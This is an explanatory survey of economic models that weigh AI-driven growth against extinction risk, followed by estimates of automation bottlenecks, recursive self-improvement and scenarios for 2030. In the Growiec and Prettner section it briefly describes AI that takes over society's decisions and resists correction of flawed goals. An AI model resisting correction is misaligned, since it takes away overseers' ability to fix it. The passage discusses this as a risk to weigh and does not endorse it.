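The automation models leave out the chance that a technology kills the people who use it. Charles Jones had studied that chance before he turned to AI, in *Life and Growth* (2016). In an early draft, Jones (2013) compared research to Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do any. Research will probably raise consumption by the fraction g, but with a small probability p it causes a disaster that kills the whole generation. It is worth the risk if

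g > v·p/(1 − p)

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones later put v at about 6 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and whose year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates. Research that raises consumption by 2% then justifies a risk of death of up to 0.33%.

As people get richer, v rises. How fast it rises depends on the utility function:

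u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here u(c) is the well-being, or utility, from consuming c, and death has a utility of zero. The constant ū makes life preferable to death, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If consumption doubles, another dollar adds half as much utility when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much when γ is 2. Starting from a v of 6, the risk worth taking for 2% more consumption changes as follows:

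| Consumption relative to today | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| 100 times | 0.19% | 0.003% |

If research always carries the same risk, people in both cases eventually become rich enough to stop doing research, but much sooner when γ is 2. Jones thought this model too simple, because research also saves lives. In his fuller model, some ideas raise consumption and others reduce mortality. When γ is high enough, a growing share of scientists and workers moves into saving lives. Growth in consumption might slow from 4% a year to 1%, but it never stops.

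### Whether faster growth shortens the dangerous period

In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) extended Jones's model from individual deaths to the end of civilization. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner (2019) assumed that the annual risk of catastrophe rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. Suppose that 1% more consumption raises the risk by 1.2%, while 1% more safety spending lowers it by 1%. If both grow at the same rate, the risk keeps rising and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

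But a richer society values life more, so it should shift resources toward safety. The risk can then rise and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and humanity may survive. If consumption raises the risk much more than safety lowers it, and research runs into steeply diminishing returns, even the best policy cannot prevent a catastrophe.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a simpler argument that does not depend on policy. Suppose the annual risk depends only on the level of technology, and the world must pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safe one. If the stage lasts 100 years and the risk is 0.2% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 9.5%. Stopping in the middle would be the worst choice, because the annual risk would continue forever.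 If no safe stage exists, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

They then added a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the risk, which is proportional to

A^a·x^b

A is the most that people could consume with existing technology, and x is the fraction they actually consume. Better technology is more dangerous in itself, but because b is larger than a, it lowers the risk if people hold their consumption constant. With a at 1, b at 2 and γ at 2, the best long-run policy lets consumption grow one-third as fast as technology, and the annual risk falls at the same rate as consumption grows. If the risk is now 0.1% a year and technology grows by 3% a year, the risk falls by 1% a year and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 9.5%. If technology grows by 6% a year instead, the chance is 4.9%. With logarithmic utility, the annual risk falls too slowly, and a catastrophe is certain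 in the long run.

The argument also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while more dangerous technology arrives faster. In that case, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Faster AI progress is therefore reassuring only if research on controlling AI speeds up too.

The effect of faster growth on extinction risk also depends on the source of the risk. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, so reaching a safer world sooner reduces the total risk. But the danger of a new technology may come from trying it for the first time, as in Jones's Russian roulette. In that case, developing it sooner doesn't change the risk, but never developing it avoids the risk. If rushing makes each trial more dangerous, faster development increases the total risk. Many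 fears about losing control of AI are about the danger of trying a new technology for the first time.

According to a summary of his paper on existential risk, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original model treated consumption as the source of risks that probably come from technology. If they do come from technology, people's willingness to give up consumption is not a strong reason to expect the risks to fall. The 2024 model treats technology itself as dangerous, which partly answers this objection, but it still assumes that people can buy safety by consuming less. This assumption is plausible for pandemics, where money pays for vaccines and monitoring, but less certain for a superintelligent AI that nobody knows how to control.

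In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth raises consumption and lowers the total risk up to that rate, but beyond it people have to choose between higher consumption and lower risk.

### Jones on an annual risk from AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered that choice for an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but might cause human extinction. In his first model, the AI carries the same risk, p, in every year of use. Society should use it until the value of a year of life, v, rises to g/p, and then shut it down. With a risk of 1% a year, this happens when v reaches 10:

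| | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v rises by only 1 each time consumption multiplies by 2.7, so raising v from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ at 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, and a 57% increase is enough.

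If the risk is 2% a year instead, g/p is 5, which is below 6, so society should never turn the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones described both risk figures as "completely made up". Under logarithmic utility, moving from the lower figure to the higher one reduces the chance of extinction that humanity should accept from one in three to zero.

### Why infinite income justifies little risk

Jones's second model avoids this problem by calculating the largest risk worth taking. In the model, AI either kills everyone immediately or is safe forever. If people survive, consumption either grows by 10% a year instead of 2% or becomes infinite at once, which is faster than a Type II explosion.

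If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. Utility is 6 now, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, the gamble would be worth taking at an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14%.

But people would also get richer without AI. Jones discounts future utility by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for mortality, so a constant stream of utility is worth 50 times its annual value. Infinite consumption is therefore worth 7 × 50 = 350. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, utility starts 1 below its maximum and the gap shrinks by 2% a year. Discounted, that gap is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so life without AI is worth 325. The largest acceptable risk is

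1 − 325/350 = 7.1%

If utility has a maximum, infinite income is worth little because ordinary growth would eventually provide most of the benefit. Logarithmic utility has no maximum, so it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite income. Jones found that conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt logarithmic utility for gambles this large.

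### Why longer life changes the answer

An AI capable of such growth might also cure diseases. Suppose it halves annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, so a constant stream of utility is worth about 67 times its annual value instead of 50. Infinite consumption is then worth 467, and the acceptable risk rises to 30%.

Most of that comes from longer life. If mortality halved but consumption still grew by only 2% a year, the acceptable risk would be 26%. Extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does, because people can enjoy each of them at close to the maximum utility. Jones's results for the largest acceptable risk are:

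| | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on medical progress. If safer, more specialized systems could achieve the same progress, the case for building a dangerous general-purpose AI would be weaker. The model does not include this option.

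### A planner who would almost never build it

Growiec and Prettner studied AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions in society. They distinguished between AI whose goals are wrong from the start and AI that has good goals at first but resists correction when those goals turn out to be flawed. If each problem has a 10% chance of occurring, the total risk of extinction is 19%.

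Their planner discounts the future by 3% a year and expects AI to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% with logarithmic utility, but only about one in 87,000 with γ = 2. If the annual risk also rises with consumption, the planner with γ = 2 never builds the AI.

The limit of one in 87,000 is much stricter than Jones's 4.9% for 10% growth, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life rather than anything about AI. Their utility function equals zero when consumption is 1, and their results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000. If those are dollars, a person living on one dollar a year is indifferent between life and death. With γ at 2, a year of life today is then worth 47,000 years of consumption, or about $2 billion. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, their equations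 give a limit of about 8%. Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life far above anything people's behavior suggests.

Growiec and Prettner also calculated that, even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, this sacrifice would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The figure is a maximum and assumes the risk is removed completely, so it does not show how much to spend on research that might fail.

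The claim that the world spends too little on AI safety is easier to defend. Standard estimates value an American life at about $10 million. At that value, reducing the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would be worth about $34 billion to Americans alone, without counting future generations. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Nobody knows how much safety research it would take to reduce the risk by that much, but even very inefficient research could be worth funding.

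### Waiting for a safer system

Jones's planner must choose between building the AI now and never building it, but Jones acknowledged that safety research might lower the risk of extinction and make it better to wait. Suppose AI offers infinite consumption with a 10% risk today, and ten years of research would cut the risk to 2%. With γ at 2 and no change in mortality, building now is worth 315, never building 325, and waiting 336. A risk that is too high to accept today can therefore be a reason to delay AI rather than ban it permanently.

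Tom Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in a forum post. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had kept him from finding the best solution, and that with the error fixed, a pause was optimal in some cases. How long a pause is worthwhile depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, which is even harder to estimate than the risk. Growiec and Prettner collected experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI, which range from 0% to almost 100%. Most of Jones's limits fall well inside that range, so his model cannot determine whether to proceed.

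### Future generations

When Jones gave the future more weight by reducing the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halved mortality, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

The second result depends on how the planner values population. Jones gave a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. A planner who cares about the average well-being of the people alive at each date would accept no risk, because longer lives leave that average unchanged.

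Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk of dying in both cases. Jones noted that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### Competition between countries

In all of these models, a single planner makes the decision. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, objected that Aschenbrenner's model leaves out rivalry between states. Governments may develop dangerous technology because they fear defeat by a rival, no matter how rich their citizens are.

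Jones's numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that two equally rich countries can each build an AI that brings its own citizens infinite consumption but carries a 10% risk of killing everyone in both countries. If both build one, the risk is 12%. With γ at 2 and no change in mortality, the outcomes for either country are:

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not build | 325 | 293 |
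| Country builds | 315 | 308 |

Both countries do best if neither builds. But a country that expects the other to build should build too, since it would otherwise face most of the risk and get none of the benefit. An agreement could work without punishments if each country could check that the other was complying.

If one country had half the consumption of the other, its people would have more to gain from growth, and the largest risk they would accept would be 14% instead of 7.1%. The poorer country would then build the AI whatever its rival did. The richer country would do best to build it too, accepting a risk it would have rejected if it were deciding alone.

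## How tight the bottlenecks are: estimates and simulations since 2021

How much risk is worth taking depends on how much growth AI would bring. Jones assumed a rate of 10% a year without deriving it, and the 2017 models could not be used to derive a better one. In those models, essential human tasks limit output by an amount that depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) and on which human tasks remain. Since 2021, economists have tried to estimate both.

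### Arguments and simulations from Epoch AI

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They found three reasons to think it could. First, a workforce of AI systems can expand with the economy, which would restore the increasing returns to scale that drove earlier accelerations. Second, that workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a short period would produce a large gain in output within a few years, which could happen even if bottlenecks eventually limited output.

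Erdil and Besiroglu also weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. None decisively ruled out explosive growth, but they thought high confidence in it was unwarranted because nobody knew how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much shortages of land, energy and capital would hold back growth. Their review of the arguments could not measure how tight the bottlenecks are.

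Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that combines a model of AI development with models of automation and growth. Investors buy computing power, which makes AI more capable. AI then automates more tasks and raises output, part of which pays for more computing power. Adjustment costs keep investors from building everything at once. Users can change the parameters in an online version, so a run with explosive growth shows what follows from that user's assumptions, not that the assumptions are right.

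### Jones and Tonetti on past automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used historical evidence. They set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. A 2022 meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and co-authors put that elasticity at 0.3 on average, and other recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argued that these figures are upper bounds on σ. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks and shift spending between existing ones. The capital–labor elasticity reflects both responses, but σ reflects only the shift in spending.

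The argument depends on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If that elasticity were 1.25, as Karabarbounis and Neiman found, the upper bound would not even establish that tasks are complements.

Jones and Tonetti also pointed to computers' share of American business income. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has increased enormously. When σ is below one, an input's share of income falls as the input becomes plentiful.

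In the task model, a machine that can do a task is a perfect substitute for a person at that task, whatever the value of σ. Better AI adds to the tasks machines can do and need not change σ. Estimates of σ from past technology therefore remain relevant until people no longer do any essential task. They could mislead sooner if AI let firms reorganize production so that an essential task became unnecessary.

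To measure how much automation had already happened, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did one-third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

They combined this with official productivity data and calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

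These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated tasks half as fast as those answers imply, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The draft carries a warning that the numbers may change, and they already have. In February 2026, the Marginal Revolution blog post *Past Automation and Future A.I* quoted an abstract that put the gap at 5 points or more in a slightly different comparison. In the abstract of the March draft, the gap is at least 3 points.

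### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research and research speed up automation. In one simulation, where machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference over the next 75 years.

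In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

Both results depend partly on the simulations' starting conditions. The faster economy initially grows at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. In the slower one, other influences initially reduce annual productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points, and Jones and Tonetti let this drag fade to zero. If the drag had disappeared by 2075, its removal alone could account for the whole rise in growth from 2% to 2.5%.

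### How much depends on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now receive the fraction s of national income, output multiplies by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this to software, which is about 2% of the economy, to half of all the work people do, which is about one-third, and to everything except a last 5%:

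| σ between tasks | Software | Half of human work | 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 | 500 billion |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The value of σ hardly matters for software unless it is close to one, but it matters more than anything else when automation is nearly complete. In that case, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, both values that economists regard as reasonable, lifts the ceiling on output from 3.6 to 20 times today's level.

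The middle column understates the gain, because the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If half of all workers lose their jobs to AI, move into the jobs that remain and do them equally well, output rises by 48% instead of 19% with σ at 0.3. Investment in more machines would raise output further.

The long-run forecast is just as sensitive. Jones and Tonetti derived a condition like the one for partial automation in the 2017 paper, for an economy in which the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes if a number they call Φ exceeds one. For private business it is 0.95. According to their approximate formula,

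Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.7/(1 − σ))/3

where 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in human productivity, 1.7 is the automation rate and 3 is total growth. Φ then reaches one when σ is only 0.32. The economy that merely continues past trends is therefore very close to an eventual explosion, although it would take a long time to get there.

The historical record counts against the higher values in the table. If firms automated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year and σ were 0.75, automation alone should have made workers about 6.8% more effective every year. The measured figure since 1950 is 2.3%, so something else would have had to reduce annual productivity growth by more than four percentage points for seven decades. This argument again relies on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate.

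### Whether AI can replace computing power in research

AI could improve rapidly before the rest of the economy changed, so bottlenecks in AI research matter separately from those in the wider economy. Researchers at AI companies need computing power to test their ideas. If AI systems took over the researchers' thinking, the companies would have far more ideas but no more computing power. Whether progress could still accelerate would depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power.

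In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor from changes in their relative prices, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two inputs are substitutes in the simplest version of their model, but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models.

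The difference comes from what counts as an experiment. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size. But if the models it needs to test also require ten times as much computing, it can run no more experiments than before. Which definition is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small models, and data from four companies over ten years are too limited to settle that. The estimates also describe human researchers, and AI systems might waste fewer experiments.

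People can be a bottleneck in research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements and separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same computing power do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the task model with σ at 0.5, greater efficiency leaves the ceiling on research unchanged, but halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises it fourfold. The paper leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it addresses only the human bottleneck.

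Time is another constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly toward zero. If developing each new model takes at least three months, at most four rounds fit into a year. Growth could still accelerate faster than any exponential, but not become infinite at a finite date. The growth models in the 2017 paper have no such delay.

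### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven co-authors, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, combined the available evidence in a single calculation. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power for training. That requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large.

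Their calculation follows one improvement around the loop:

1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency means that developers need 1% less computing power to train an equally capable model. It raises AI capability by about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.
2. Each additional point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so research effort rises by about 0.6%.
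3. In the past, efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so the extra effort produces another 0.6% gain in efficiency.

The next round adds about 0.35%, and the total approaches 2.4%. AI more than doubles the effect of outside improvements, but the process dies out without them. The process would sustain itself only if each point on the index made research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" but appeared to be strengthening.

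The 9% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, most of which rely on the engineers' own judgment. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for one of its models. Writing code faster also does not speed up research by the same factor if experiments or decisions become the bottleneck.

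The third step is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments all triple every year. One estimate they cite, which includes every stage of development, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, the same research effort yields about twice as much progress, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The current 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But companies have recently devoted much more computing power to AI systems that help with research. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort yields less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

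Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before. AI might also get better at writing efficient code, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at other valuable work. AI research would then accelerate without speeding up economic growth.

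In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose". They did not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for identifying what AI companies would have to publish to narrow the range, such as how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI assistance.

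### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, brought together an author of the survey and an author of the 2017 paper. They modeled the American economy to 2030 under three assumptions about how much cognitive work AI does and how much it helps. AI affects only management, professional, sales and office jobs, and the workers it displaces must look for jobs elsewhere. The results for the start of 2030 are:

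| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
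| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all the additional income. Electricians and nursing assistants gain because their work becomes scarce relative to everything else, while many office workers lose their jobs or take lower pay.

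Korinek and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities. The model sets σ at 0.5, a value that Acemoglu and Restrepo had assumed and that comes from a 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Charles Jones used 0.3 in one paper and 0.5 in another within the same year, which suggests that the evidence only loosely constrains the choice.

The extreme scenario looks hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's small gains. In it, AI performs 30% of human work, which initially accounts for 18% of national income, and slightly more than doubles productivity at those tasks. GDP rises by 32%. With σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that even infinite productivity at that work would raise output by only 22%.

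This is because the formula holds everything else constant, while in the scenario workers change jobs and the capital stock grows by 56%. That growth depends on the generous assumption that investors supply 3% more capital when the return on renting it out rises by 1%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledged that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justified the assumption by noting that investors all over the world finance computing equipment, which can be built within a year or two. If investment responded less, growth and wages would both be lower.

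Other assumptions make the extreme scenario too mild. The model has no rapid progress in robotics, and faster research does not speed up automation. It therefore cannot produce an explosion, and AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The model also omits catastrophic risks.

Anthropic published the paper through its own institute. The starting estimate of how much work AI affects comes from data on the use of its Claude models, and the company has an interest in how governments and investors view AI. But the paper lists every assumption, and readers can change the main ones in an online tool.

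The scenarios barely differ before 2028, so one would expect muted effects on jobs and output in 2026 under both the extreme and the modest scenario.

### How long people remain the bottleneck

The case for slow growth is that AI is being adopted slowly and that physical work remains essential. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI did only about 10% of the work it could already help with. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

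Even after firms adopt AI, some work will still need people, such as calming a patient with dementia or rewiring an old building. If 5% of the economy always needs people and σ is 0.3, output can never exceed 3.6 times its present level without improvements in that 5%. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate substantially only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner.

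The opposing case is that the tasks still done by humans will also be automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' view of bottlenecks as serious constraints. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, because he expects automation to happen earlier. A low σ does not rule this out, because σ determines how much an unautomated task limits output but not how long the task will remain unautomated.

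A low σ also strengthens the incentive to automate the last tasks. In the example with 5% of the economy left to people, income would eventually grow 3.6-fold and nearly all of it would go to those tasks, so spending on them would rise about 72-fold. Like the million-dollar robot in Trammell and Korinek's example, a machine too expensive to use today could then become worthwhile, if it can be built at all.

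The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as σ. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the human share of tasks would take almost 80 years to fall from 19% to 5%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, the same fall would take about 32 years. The extreme scenario implies that AI takes over almost 9% of the remaining human work each year between mid-2026 and 2030. At that rate, the fall would take about 15 years, but only if robots could do the physical work that the scenario leaves to people.
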